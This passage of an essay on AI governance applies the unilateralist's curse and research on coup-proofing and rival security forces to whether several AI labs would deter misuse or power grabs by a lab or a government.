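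Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should act alone less often. One way to follow it is to demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one version of their calculation, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when it has one counterpart, or above 1 when it has three. The agents don't need to communicate, but each has to know roughly how many others could take the same step.

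Another method is to let one member decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person choose. This removes most of the bias because there is only one decision, and a single project would work similarly. But the group would then depend entirely on the tallest person's judgment, including any personal bias. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a majority vote does better and comes close to the result for someone who knows the true value, because one extreme estimate can't decide the outcome.

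Scientists have paused risky research together without merging their laboratories. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. The example supports joint rules for the riskiest AI work, although AI companies would be under pressure to resume because of hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments, which the microbiologists didn't have.

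A vote among the leading labs would have its own bias, toward optimists. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't take an action because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. People who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build don't run frontier labs, so a vote of lab heads would exclude them, along with nearly everyone else who would have to live with the result.

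The opposite mistake is possible when every member has a veto, because the most pessimistic member can stop something that would benefit everyone. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most of its important resolutions, though many vetoes reflect national interests more than honest mistakes. Will MacAskill's proposed international project avoids this problem by requiring two-thirds support for major decisions. If it required all nine founders to agree, one government could stop the others from deploying a useful safety system.

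A principle of conformity would also discourage some of the people who expose abuse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognize as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them, but they suspect that unilateral successes are easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that a wider vote, including people who couldn't have leaked the papers themselves, might have supported Ellsberg.

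*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the benefits of acting alone usually far outweigh the costs. It cites Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and led others to freedom. Dissenters already face punishment, lost funding and pressure to be loyal, so the essay argues that another general rule in favor of conformity would hold back progress. It accepts that some subjects, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but describes altruists acting alone as at most a minor danger there.

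That last claim seems too relaxed for AI, since a lab might sincerely believe that publishing a dangerous model would protect people from monopoly. But the essay is right that labs shouldn't need their rivals' permission for everything. They could agree to act together on irreversible steps, such as releasing the weights of a very capable model, and still leave each lab and employee free to report abuse to officials. Someone usually has time to check a report, even a mistaken one.

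The original calculation also assumes that everyone is pursuing the common good. A lab can make money from a release that could harm other people, so it may go ahead even when its estimate of the danger is accurate. Labs may also disagree about what surveillance the government should be allowed to conduct. Pooling their estimates won't settle that kind of disagreement, and it would be better for a legislature to decide it.

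### Rival security forces and coups

Many rulers have tried to protect themselves by dividing armed force among organizations that might resist each other, a strategy political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin said in an interview with Hamilton College that it usually means building a presidential guard, militarized police force or militia outside the army's chain of command. The new force needs access to the places that plotters would have to capture to be able to intercept a coup.

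There is better evidence on counterbalancing than on rival AI labs, because there have been many coups to study. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes a record of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which De Bruin built from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. Her record includes failures, whereas many earlier studies concentrated on rulers who counterbalanced their armies and stayed in power, so it was hard to tell whether the extra forces were the reason.

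De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coups already under way were less likely to succeed against rulers with rival security forces. She considered whether plotters might have trouble coordinating, because commanders of separate forces seldom meet, or whether some soldiers might have reasons to resist. In her 16 case studies, which covered 12 failed coups and four successful ones, resistance mattered much more than coordination. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, members of a rival force have good reason to resist because the new rulers might disband it.

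A rival lab would have a similar motive if it expected to lose its independence after another lab seized power, but it might not have the means. Matthews studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters were much more likely to succeed if they captured the leader. A separate presidential guard made capture substantially less likely. The guard helps because it is armed and nearby. A lab has no troops, so it would have to warn the people who do, or give them AI good enough to repair their systems before the attacker took control.

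Rival forces did not make coup attempts less common. De Bruin found that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year, possibly because the army resented it. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin acknowledged that she couldn't rule out the alternative explanation that rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create a new force.

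A rise in attempts can cancel out the benefit of stopping a larger share of them. The Strategy Bridge notes that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. Suppose that ten attempts would normally produce five successful coups, and that maintaining rival forces cuts the success rate to one in three but provokes 15 attempts. There would still be five successful coups. These numbers are also invented, but they show a weakness in the calculation for AI labs, which assumes that adding labs doesn't change how often each one attempts misuse. If competition raised each lab's chance of an attempt from 2 to 4 percent, four labs that blocked half of each other's attempts would be no safer than one lab at 2 percent.

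De Bruin's finding about new forces suggests that preserving several labs may be safer than creating rivals to one that already dominates. The head of a dominant project might see a new competitor as a threat and act before that competitor was strong enough to interfere. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also describes military retaliation as a significant risk for dictators who divide their forces and, drawing on other research, describes timing as essential to success. A government that planned to merge the labs now and divide them later might therefore find dividing them much more dangerous than merging them.

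Even a failed coup can do a lot of harm. De Bruin found that an armed rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war, and contrasted a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that led to war. The calculation for AI labs treats a blocked attempt as harmless. With four labs that each block half of their rivals' attempts, there is a 1.0 percent chance of a successful misuse and a 6.8 percent chance of attempts that all fail. If a period of failed attempts did more than about 15 percent as much harm as a successful one, four labs would be worse than one. Two labs using AI to attack each other's computer systems might easily do that much damage to everyone who depended on them.

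Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, called De Bruin's book the most comprehensive account of the subject to date, but wanted to see how the results for coup success changed with other measures of counterbalancing. His own research had also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups.

De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. Her book doesn't cover self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes more power illegally. This is a serious limitation here because the rival forces in her data usually answer to the ruler. They help protect the ruler from the army, but they don't protect the public when the ruler abuses power, and other scholars have found that dividing the security forces can encourage them to repress civilians. Her results therefore give some support to buying military AI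 from several labs, so that no single developer can seize control of it. They give much less reason to think that those labs would stop a president from taking power illegally.
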